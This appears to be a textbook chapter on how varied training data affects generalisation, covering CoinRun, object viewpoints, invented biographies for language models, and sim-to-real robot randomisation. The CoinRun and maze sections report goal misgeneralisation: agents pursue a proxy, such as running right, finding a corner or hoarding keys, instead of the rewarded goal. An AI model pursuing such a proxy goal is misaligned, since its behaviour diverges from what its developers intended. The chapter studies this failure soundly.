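Some of these agents practised on a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. Others got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, so agents with more levels had less practice on each. Cobbe and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each of two network designs, then tested the agents on new levels without further training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

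| Levels in training | Three-layer network, practised levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks solved almost every level they had practised on but only two thirds of the new ones. More levels closed the gap, but the number needed depended on the network and the game. The deeper network solved 91% of new levels after practising on 2,000, while the three-layer network reached 90% only when it practised on a new level every time. In a maze game where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, the agent solved 87% of new mazes after training on 16,000 and needed 64,000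 to reach 98%.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on 500 levels while covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours, a method they compare to domain randomisation. These agents did better on new levels. Replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones helped even more, though in runs that lasted twice as long. All of these tests used new levels from the same generator, so they measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar layouts, not with a distribution shift.

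### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun the layout changes from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent can therefore earn the full reward either by heading for the coin or by running right, and its score on ordinary levels does not show which it is doing. To find out, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a later suite of computer-generated games. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

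Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one training rewarded. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network in the 2018 experiment needed to play new levels well. But the levels varied only in layout, so the agents had no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end.

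The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages reduced it further. Because these agents had trained on some levels like those in the test, the result does not show how they would handle a change that training never included.

The two-feature classifier discussed earlier needed 11% randomisation because its shortcut was more reliable in training than its core feature. In CoinRun, touching the coin always earns the reward, so the best policy should drop the shortcut as soon as any coins move. But dropping it gains little reward, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on remedies for goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected a moved coin in 59.13% of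 levels, while a program that made random rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, the agent's 59% might be mistaken for partial success at finding coins.

If similar rates applied in the 2021 experiment, agents that ignored the coin would miss the reward in about 45% of the altered levels, or about 0.9% of all training levels when 2% were altered. So a very small difference in reward was enough to change behaviour a great deal. The further improvement above 2% suggests that training moves gradually towards the best policy rather than switching to it at a threshold.

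Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level collected coins anywhere in the level, although they had never seen one in the other four fifths. In this case, decorrelating the coin from the end of the level worked even though the training positions did not cover the whole level.

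Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze game. Agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

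Agents can also learn shortcuts based on features other than position. Another maze agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the reward was the same whether the agent pursued one or the other. In a third game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so agents needed every key to maximise their reward. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

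### Objects from unseen angles

Madan and colleagues studied the same problem in pictures, using the grid of object categories and viewpoints described earlier. The car grid had 25 combinations, and the researchers reserved five for testing. Every training set had 3,400 pictures, so a set with ten combinations had about 340 pictures of each and a set with all twenty had about 170. They repeated the experiment with 70,000 photographs of six types of toy vehicle on a turntable, seen from six angles, and with 54,000 images of handwritten digits in nine positions or at nine sizes.

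The average of two scores, one for naming the object and one for reporting its viewpoint, rose steadily on the reserved combinations, so the results do not show how many combinations are enough. One of the two scores sometimes fell while the average rose, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random selection of combinations.

The researchers tested whether accuracy improved only because a training set with more angles is likely to include some close to the reserved one, so that the test picture resembles a training picture. They began with the angles closest to the reserved ones and then added more distant ones. Accuracy still rose, even though the training set became less similar to the test as it grew. More combinations also helped networks name cars seen from behind after training only on views between the front and the side. They also helped networks report the viewpoint of four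 car models that were not in the training set.

However, the benefit of varying the digits' positions depended on a network design that already suited the task. ResNet-18, the standard image network in these tests, ends with *pooling*, an operation that combines what the network detects in different parts of the image and makes the result depend less on position. When Madan and colleagues removed pooling, the network's ability to recognise digits in unseen positions fell to the baseline.

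The researchers also looked for a mechanism inside the networks. They expected success to depend on units that respond to one category whatever the viewpoint, or to one viewpoint whatever the category. For a unit that prefers one category, they calculated

$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}.$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the unit's average activity for its preferred category and $\bar{a}$ is its average for the others. $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints. For example, a unit that averages 0.9 for one car model and 0.3 for the rest has a selectivity $S$ of 0.5. If its activity for the preferred model ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 across viewpoints, its invariance $I$ is 0.8 and its specialisation $\Gamma$ is about 0.63.

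As the training sets grew more varied, median specialisation and accuracy on the reserved combinations both rose. This fits the proposed mechanism but does not show that specialised units caused the improvement in accuracy, since greater variety could produce both.

### Invented biographies

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Developers often follow this with *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of training on examples of a particular task. If a model should be able to answer questions about a fact, the fact's wording is a nuisance factor. The effect of wording is hard to study with real text, because nobody knows how many times or in what forms a given fact appeared in a model's training data.

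In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided the difficulty by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 possible wordings. In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order. The researchers pretrained a model of 124 million parameters on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked it about the other half.

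The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies but left the model and training settings unchanged.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people not used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One wording, standard order | 9.7% |
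| One wording, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled in five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

Shuffling the facts in each biography once lowered accuracy. Every order of facts then appeared somewhere in the dataset, but each person's facts still appeared in only one order. Presenting each person's facts in five orders raised accuracy to 70%. Similarly, the basic dataset already contained about 50 wordings of each kind of sentence, but each person appeared in only one of them. Variety across the dataset did not help unless the same fact appeared in varied forms.

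To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at successive points in the biography. With the basic data, the classifier's accuracy was about 2% until the words just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had linked the employer to the combination of facts before it, somewhat like a rule that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied communications at a certain university works at a certain company. This works in a biography, where those facts always come first, but not for questions, which contain only the name. Birth dates were an exception that supports this explanation. They came directly after the name, and the model answered 33% of questions about them correctly.

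When each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifier could predict nearly every attribute from the name onwards. Repeating the full name in every sentence had a similar effect without shuffling. With five wordings per person in the standard order, repeating the name raised the classifier's accuracy for employers at the earliest point in the biography from 5.5% to 98.1%.

Allen-Zhu and Li found another remedy besides varying the biographies. When they mixed questions about half the people into pretraining from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. They compare this to a pupil studying past exam papers. Both methods sometimes required the model to recall a fact from the person's name alone during training. Varying some people's biographies also improved answers about others who had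 only one, so a trainer may not need to rewrite every document.

### The plateau before facts are learned

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used similar biographies to track when a model learns facts. The researchers varied the wording throughout and tested each person's facts in sentences that the model had never seen used for that person. The 44-million-parameter model soon learned how common each birthplace or employer was. It then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

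During the plateau, the model gradually attended more to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Attention is the mechanism by which a Transformer, the standard design for language models, draws information from earlier tokens. To test whether this change in attention mattered, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns taken from a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau.

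They also found that the plateau is shorter if some people appear much more often than others, but that this slows the later learning of the rare ones. Models stored more facts when the mixture changed during training than when it stayed fixed. The number of people is a relevant feature, since every new person brings new facts to learn. The results still bear on irrelevant variation because they show that a model trained on broad data can be making progress while its learning curve is flat, and that starting with narrow data and broadening it later may help.

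### One hundred facts in ten templates

Rewriting a biography can change its vocabulary and grammar at once, and reshuffling it also changes where each fact appears. To separate such changes, *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) replaced English with an artificial language of 203 tokens. Of these, 200 form 100 facts, each pairing a source token with the target token that it must always lead to. The other three are filler, generated by a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each token depends only on the one before it.

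A template consists of a Markov chain and two slots, one for the source in the first half of the sequence and one for the target in the second. Every sequence is 50 tokens long. In a test, the model receives the first half and must write the second. The researchers check whether it produces the right target, whether it puts a fact token in the right slot and nowhere else, and whether its filler follows the chain.

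The researchers varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared in during training, from one (a share of 0.1) to nine (0.9). Each fact and each template appeared about equally often at every setting. Only the pairing of facts with templates changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of decorrelating the two. The researchers trained a small four-layer Transformer for 30,000 updates and averaged the results over three runs.

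At every setting, the model eventually learned the fact-template pairings it was trained on. Its performance on new pairings depended on how the templates differed from one another.

| How the ten templates differ | Recall of facts at low diversity | Other effects at low diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Slots differ, filler follows one chain | Severe failure | Slow progress or failure in placing facts |
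| Filler follows ten chains, slots are the same | Slight delay | Filler drifts away from the correct chain |
| Both slots and chains differ | Failure | Failures in both placement and filler |

The recall failures occurred when each fact appeared in one or two templates. When every template has the same slots, the model can reliably use position to find the facts, so it needs less variety to separate them from the filler. A model trained on a fact in only one template may fail to recall it in another if the slots move. Low diversity could also damage the filler, which is unrelated to the facts. With ten chains and fewer than three templates per fact, the model's filler became less accurate on new pairings as training continued.

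The more templates a fact appeared in, the longer the model took to learn it, even in templates from the training set. After about 3,000 updates, a middle level of diversity therefore gave the best recall on new pairings. Each fact appeared in enough templates for the model to separate it from its surroundings, but not so many that the model had barely begun to learn it. By 4,000 updates the runs with high diversity were improving, and by 16,000 they had caught up. Extra training did not, however, fix the recall failures caused by low diversity.

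A model trained with too little variety recalls familiar pairings almost perfectly but new ones poorly, whereas a model that needs more training recalls both poorly. Model size did not change this pattern. Behnia and colleagues found that a ten-layer model learned faster than a one-layer model but still failed to recall facts at very low diversity.

### Swapping layers between models

Even when each fact appears in only one template, a model that recalls facts correctly in all ten achieves the lowest possible training loss. Behnia and colleagues therefore looked for the part of the network that prevented training from finding this solution. They took one model trained at a diversity of 0.1 and another trained at 0.9, then moved parts between the models or retrained those parts.

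A Transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Several layers then transform these numbers, and a final *unembedding* layer converts the result into a prediction of the next token. The researchers first froze everything in the narrowly trained model except the unembedding layer, which they retrained on varied data. This helped very little, so the earlier layers had not extracted the information that the final one needed. The researchers then froze the earlier layers of the broadly trained model and trained a new unembedding layer on narrow data alone, and the resulting model generalised perfectly. When they unfroze the earlier layers and continued training on the narrow data, performance fell.

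The researchers then trained new models on narrow data, supplying each with one or more parts from the broadly trained model. Both the slots and the chains varied in these tests. Supplying either the embeddings or the attention patterns almost completely restored the placement of facts and greatly improved the filler, but recall improved only when the researchers supplied the unembedding layer as well. Supplying that layer alone was not enough, though it did account for the slow learning at high diversity. With a well-trained unembedding layer fixed in place, models learned facts at about the same speed whatever the diversity.

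These experiments show that training can settle on a poor solution when a good one is available, and that good layers can deteriorate if later training is narrow. The layers may have different roles in other settings, since this model was tiny and the language had only three filler tokens.

### Thresholds and early costs compared

The experiments with games, pictures and texts show no common threshold, partly because the researchers counted different things. In CoinRun, the deeper network needed about 2,000 levels to solve nine in ten new ones, while the three-layer network needed an unlimited supply. The 2% of levels with a moved coin also comes to about 2,000 in a training set of 100,000, but that figure measures how often a shortcut must fail before agents begin to abandon it. The 2% share does not hold for every shortcut, since agents in the maze with the cheese relied on location even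 when the cheese was not always in the corner.

More varied training data slowed early learning or worsened performance on familiar cases in all three settings. Madan and colleagues found that accuracy fell somewhat on the combinations in the training set, and the artificial language took more updates to learn at high diversity. In CoinRun, the three-layer network's success rate on training levels fell from 99.5% with 100 levels to 89.2% with 16,000, but the deeper network's fell by just over one percentage point. This decline can reverse as more levels are added. Cobbe and colleagues made a harder version of the game with several coins per level and trained agents for two billion steps. The average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The researchers suggest that a wide range of levels includes easier ones,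 which teach skills that help with the rest.

Because of this early disadvantage, a short trial can make useful variation look harmful. If Behnia and colleagues had stopped after 3,000 updates, they would have concluded that nine templates per fact were too many. Researchers who compare training sets at equal computing budgets should therefore try more than one budget.

In all of these experiments, it mattered which feature was varied. Training on a hundred thousand layouts did not stop agents from learning a shortcut based on the coin's position, and rewording the biographies helped much less than both rewording and reordering them. It also mattered whether each individual item was presented in varied ways. The basic biographies used about 50 wordings and the artificial language used all ten templates at every setting, so both datasets were varied overall, but the models failed because each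 person or fact appeared in too few of those wordings or templates.

### The limits of an invented world

This kind of count is possible only because the researchers wrote the list of templates. Web pages are not labelled with their templates, facts and filler, and photographs are not labelled with everything that varies in them. To repeat the *Facts in Stats* experiment on real text, a developer would first have to decide when two sentences share a template. Paraphrasing real text may also change its emphasis or meaning, which can't happen in an invented language where the facts and the filler have separate vocabularies. Behnia and colleagues note that web text is noisy and unbalanced in ways that their experiment leaves out.

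Even when researchers control everything in a training environment, they can't tell in advance which shortcut a model will take. The CoinRun agents could have been running to the right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, since both led to the same behaviour in training. Langosco and colleagues had to make the wall permeable to find out which. In all 114 trials where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. But the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, so one training process had produced two different shortcuts in the same agent.

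The researchers also chose the test. They moved the coin because they knew it had always been in one place, and they varied its position in training because they knew the test would move it. Such an experiment can show that varying a known factor corrects a known failure, but a developer cannot learn from it which factors will change once a system is in use, or how often several will change together.

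Finally, the thresholds come mostly from networks trained from scratch. Madan and colleagues avoided pretraining so that biases in standard image collections would not affect their results, and the agents in CoinRun learned only from the game. A model pretrained on millions of photographs or documents has already been exposed to many kinds of variation. It might need fewer varied examples than these networks did, or it might already rely on shortcuts that the new examples do not correct.

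## Transfer trials from simulation to real robots

A roboticist can vary a simulated world one feature at a time, as researchers did in CoinRun, but the final test is on a physical robot. Roboticists call the differences between simulation and the real world the *reality gap*. Some are differences in appearance, such as lighting and texture, which are nuisance factors for a robot that has to find an object or avoid a wall. Others are in hidden parameters such as friction, mass and delay.

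### Flying down hallways

In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to steer using single images from an ordinary camera. They modelled twelve hallways and used nine for training. They randomised the wall textures, the lights and the camera's height and angle, and also varied the furniture. A network divided each image into a 41 by 41 grid and scored the direction through each cell by how well it would keep the drone clear of obstacles. The network first learned which directions had a metre of open space ahead, then improved its scores using simulated flights in every direction.

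In two university buildings, the drone flew 219 metres and collided ten times. With the network from the first stage of training alone, it collided 20 times in 216 metres. Both networks had trained in randomised hallways, so this comparison shows the effect of the second stage, not of randomisation. The drone also crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it. The simulator had no surfaces of this kind.

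To test the effect of randomisation itself, Sadeghi and Levine had networks mark the open space in 620 real images of hallways, a task that air currents could not disturb. A network trained on the nine hallways with random textures and lighting did better than one trained on the same number of images of those hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings. That result is less clear evidence for randomisation, because the reconstruction had less variety in layout as well as in texture.

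### Finding objects on a table

Tobin and colleagues set themselves a task that needs more precision. Their network received one camera image and had to report the position of a particular object on a table. They trained a detector for each of eight geometric shapes, including a cone, a cube and a pyramid. For every training image the program drew at random:

- the positions and textures of all objects on the table, including up to ten *distractors*, which the network had to ignore;
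- the textures of the table, floor, background and robot;
- the number, position and shine of the lights;
- the camera's position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, its angle and its field of view;
- the noise added to the image.

Every texture was a plain colour, a blend of two colours or a chequered pattern, and the scenes looked nothing like a real room.

The test set had 480 real images, 60 for each shape. The object was alone in a third of them, had distractors around it in another third, and was also partly hidden by a distractor in the rest. The average error was about 1.5 cm or less for most shapes, though it reached 3.2 cm for a partly hidden tetrahedron. The error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomisation had reduced the reality gap but not eliminated it.

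Tobin and colleagues then removed one kind of variation at a time. The table shows each detector's average error on real images, in centimetres, after training on 20,000 images.

| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera not randomised | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

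Leaving distractors out of training hurt performance by far the most, but only in cluttered scenes. The network seems to have learned a shortcut, because if the table never holds more than one object in training, it can find the cone by looking for whatever is on the table. Adding noise hardly mattered, and moving the camera during training helped a little even though the real camera stayed in one place.

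With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, accuracy fell sharply when the images shared fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lights. A detector trained on 10,000 images with 1,000 textures was about as accurate as one trained on only 1,000 images, so the 9,000 extra arrangements of the objects added little without new textures.

A robot arm used two of the most reliable detectors to pick objects out of increasingly cluttered scenes, and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts. With another detector, it picked out a tin of Spam from among other groceries in nine of ten attempts. These trials show that the detectors were accurate enough for grasping. Tobin and colleagues did not repeat the trials with a detector trained without randomisation, so the evidence that randomisation was responsible for this accuracy comes from the 480 images.

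### Cars on real roads

*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) trained detectors to find cars in traffic, a harder target than a single shape on a table. Its synthetic images showed cars, drawn from 36 models, placed at random in front of unrelated photographs. The cars were covered with random textures, and cones, trees and other distractors were scattered in the air around them. The paper compared 100,000 of these images with the 2,500 images of Virtual KITTI, which was designed to recreate KITTI, a standard collection of real road scenes. The detectors were tested on 500 real KITTI images and scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the cars without raising false alarms.

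| Detector | Trained on randomised images | Trained on Virtual KITTI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 | +10.2 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 | +6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 | −1.6 |

Two of the three detectors did better when trained on the crude randomised images than on Virtual KITTI, although Virtual KITTI imitated the scenes in the test. But the randomised set was forty times larger, so the table does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Tremblay and colleagues argue that this advantage is fair because random images take almost no effort to make. They also stopped training when accuracy on the test images levelled off and reported the best results, which probably inflates every score.

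All of these scores are low compared with those from training on real data. Training Faster R-CNN on 6,000 real images alone gave about 96. Training it first on randomised images and then on the 6,000 real ones gave 98.5, which cuts the remaining shortfall by more than half. Starting with Virtual KITTI instead gave about 97. Randomised images alone may have done worse than real ones partly because random placement leaves out regularities of real streets, such as rows of parked cars.

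Tremblay and colleagues trained a car detector that scored 73.7, then tested the effect of removing one kind of variation at a time from the training data. Fixing the lights lowered the score to 67.6, leaving the cars untextured lowered it to 69.0, and removing the distractors lowered it by only about one point. Distractors were vital in Tobin's tabletop experiments, but here the random photographs behind the cars may already have supplied enough clutter.

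The largest effect of randomised appearance comes from an OpenAI project that taught a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from three camera images. Without randomisation, its average error was 4° in the simulator and 129° on the real cube. An orientation picked at random would be wrong by about 127° on average, so the network had learned nothing usable about real images. With randomisation, the error was 6.5° in the simulator and 7.8° on the real cube. Each figure is the best of three training runs, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.

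### Physics the robot cannot see

Randomising the walls in a simulation teaches a network to ignore them, but friction changes the results of a robot's actions, so the robot's policy has to account for it. A *robust* policy is a single behaviour that works tolerably for every friction value in the training range, while an *adaptive* policy estimates the friction from the results of the robot's actions.

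Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, compared the two. A robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target on a table. At the start of each simulated attempt the program drew a set of physical parameters $\mu$ from a distribution $\rho_\mu$, and training maximised the average total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho_\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu)}\Big[\textstyle\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big].$$

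Here $\tau$ is everything that happens in one attempt under the policy $\pi$, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The 95 parameters included the mass of every section of the arm, the damping of every joint, the puck's friction and the time between actions. The policy did not receive $\mu$ as an input.

The robust policy chose its action from only the current state and the target. The adaptive policy was an LSTM, a network that keeps a running summary of past states and actions. If the puck slides further than expected after the first touch, the summary can record this and the next push can be gentler. Peng and colleagues also tried a network that had no summary and instead received the last eight states and actions. The simulator column shows success with random physics.

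| Policy | Physics in training | Success in simulator | Success on real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running memory | randomised | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight steps | randomised | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | randomised | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory | fixed | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of randomisation, with eight successes in twelve trials when it was used and none in ten when it wasn't. The evidence that memory helps is weaker here, since the memoryless policy would have matched the LSTM with three more successes.

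Peng and colleagues had calibrated the simulator very little, and the same commands moved the real and simulated joints along visibly different paths. To find out which parameters mattered, they trained further LSTM policies with some of the variation removed. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with the arm's masses fixed, 48% with the puck's friction fixed, 29% with the time between actions fixed, and 25% without sensor noise. Delay and noise appear to have accounted for more of the gap between simulation and reality than friction did, although friction is a more obvious candidate in a pushing task.

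The researchers also changed the real physics by sticking a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck. The policy still succeeded in 91% of attempts. Few other trials have deliberately altered the physical world to test whether a policy would still work.

### A hand with five fingers

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), OpenAI's earlier work with the same model of robot hand, reports one of the most thorough controlled tests on a physical robot. The team trained the hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one turn or completed 50 turns. The simulator was calibrated to the hand but still crude. It treated the soft fingertips as rigid and applied forces directly to the joints, which tendons pull in the real hand.

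They trained five policies, each with a different set of randomisations, and gave each ten trials on the real hand. They interleaved the trials so that wear on the robot would affect all five alike.

| Left out of training | Median turns in a row | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| Noise in the observations | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| Random physical parameters | 2 | 1 and 7 |
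| Effects missing from the simulator | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| All of these | 0 | 0 and 6 |

The "effects missing from the simulator" were rough imitations of things that the physics program did not model, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, lost tracking markers and small random shoves to the block. Fujinami and colleagues' theory of randomisation left open what happens when the real system lies outside the simulated family. The fall from 13 to 2 is some evidence that random disturbances help in that case, although the added effects also included delays, which were important in Peng's puck task too.

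Adding noise during training made little difference when a motion-capture system tracked the block accurately. When cameras and a neural network estimated the block's position much less precisely, leaving noise out of training reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5. This may also explain why Peng's arm needed noisy readings but Tobin's detectors did not need noisy images. Randomising a factor helps when the simulator's error in that factor is large enough to affect performance on the real robot.

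The results also favour memory more clearly than Peng's did. Policies without it made a median of 3.5 turns or fewer on the real hand, against 13 for the LSTM, though Andrychowicz and colleagues measured them at different times. Without randomisation, memory gave no advantage in the simulator. With randomisation, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted correctly from the LSTM's internal state after five seconds in 80% of cases. The policy had evidently picked up information about a hidden parameter, as the theory of the two-button robot would suggest.

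The hand needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task with fixed physics, and about a hundred years to reach the same performance with everything randomised. Randomisation helped only where the researchers had thought to apply it. The hand could not turn a sphere more than a few times, perhaps because they had not randomised the parameters that govern rolling.

### Automatic domain randomisation

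Andrychowicz and colleagues had tuned their ranges by hand over months, going back and forth between simulator and robot. In the Rubik's cube project, Akkaya and colleagues replaced this with *automatic domain randomisation*, which starts with no variation and widens each range as the policy improves. For each parameter $i$, the program draws a value uniformly between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. Both limits start at the value measured on the real robot. Training then repeats the following steps.

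1. The program picks one parameter at random and sets it to its lower or upper limit. It draws all the others from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy in that world and records the number of successes under the limit it is testing.
3. When enough results have accumulated for that limit, it averages them and clears the record.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit inwards. Otherwise the limit stays where it is.

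Between these tests, the program draws every parameter from its range and trains the policy with those values. Suppose the range for friction has grown to 0.9–1.1 times the measured value. The program tests the policy with friction set to exactly 1.1. If the average number of successes exceeds the high threshold, the limit moves to 1.12, for example. If the policy then performs poorly at 1.12, the limit can move back. Testing at the limit shows whether the policy works there, which an average over the whole range could hide.

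Akkaya and colleagues measured the total amount of variation by its entropy per parameter,

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Doubling every range adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. To measure the effect they went back to turning a block, with ten real trials per policy. The widths in the table follow from their entropies, with the hand-tuned ranges set to 1. Because the entropy for the hand-tuned ranges is an upper limit, the automatic ranges may have been wider still by comparison.

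| Ranges | Typical width | Training time | Average turns, simulator | Average turns, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 1 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early | 0.6 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle | 1.2 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late | 1.6 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer run | 1.9 | months | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, longest run | 2.1 | months | 46.7 | 32.0 |

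Policies trained on wider ranges transferred better, but the automatic policies also trained for longer as their ranges grew, and the last two used more computing power. The fairest comparison is between the hand-tuned policy and the late automatic one, which had the same training time and settings. They scored nearly the same in the simulator, but the automatic policy made about five times as many turns on the real hand.

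The hand-tuned ranges were at a disadvantage, however, because they dated from 2018 and the team had since modified both the hand and the simulator. When they reran the original 2018 policy, its average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0. The comparison therefore shows that ranges tuned to one version of a robot can work much less well on the next, and that automatic widening avoided this problem, though it doesn't show how well freshly tuned ranges would have done.

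Starting with narrow ranges also made learning faster. Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch, each with its ranges fixed at one of four widths that the automatic method had reached. In the simulator, all of them learned more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew, and those with the widest ranges learned slowest. Zucchet and colleagues' language models likewise stored more facts when the mixture of data changed during training. The automatic method made little difference to the vision network, whose orientation error on real images of the block was 5.1° with automatic ranges and 5.2° with hand-tuned ones.

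### How wide the ranges should be

Engineers who set ranges by hand usually start from measurements and add a margin based on experience. Training for the 2018 hand varied friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times its calibrated value and masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times their calibrated values. Peng and colleagues, who had done almost no calibration, varied the arm's masses from 0.25 to 4 times the default and its damping from 0.2 to 20 times the default.

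Another approach uses the real robot to choose the ranges. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) describes an algorithm called SimOpt. The engineer trains a policy with some initial distribution of parameters $p_{\phi_i}$ and runs it on the robot, recording what the sensors report. The program then runs the same policy in simulated worlds with parameters $\xi$ drawn from the distribution, and measures the discrepancy $D$ between each simulated recording and the real one. It shifts the distribution towards the worlds that behaved most like the robot:

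$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\ \tau_{\text{real}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\phi_{i+1}} \,\|\, p_{\phi_i}\big) \le \epsilon.$$

The condition on the right limits how much the distribution can change in one step, since the current policy has only learned to act in worlds like the old ones. The engineer then retrains the policy and repeats the cycle. Because the robot now helps determine its own training data, transferring a policy from the later rounds is no longer strictly zero-shot.

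*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) introduces DORAEMON, a method that trains policies only in simulation. It makes the distribution of simulation parameters as broad as it can while keeping the policy's probability of success above a chosen level. It does this by maximising the distribution's entropy directly, rather than testing one limit at a time as automatic domain randomisation does. A policy trained this way transferred to a real robot arm, which pushed a box of unknown weight and balance.

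Automatic domain randomisation and DORAEMON both set the width of the randomisation range by what the policy can handle, whereas SimOpt sets it by what the real robot does. Fujinami and colleagues' theory supports SimOpt's approach, since it implies that the range should match the engineer's uncertainty and shrink as data accumulate. Chen, Hu and colleagues' bound on the loss in the real world also gets worse as the range widens. Even so, the robot hand improved with wider ranges. One explanation is that both theories assume the real world is among the simulated ones. That assumption was false for a hand with soft fingertips and stretching tendons, and extra variation may have made up for some of what the simulator left out. Akkaya and colleagues instead think that a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for each of so many worlds, and so learns a general way of adapting.

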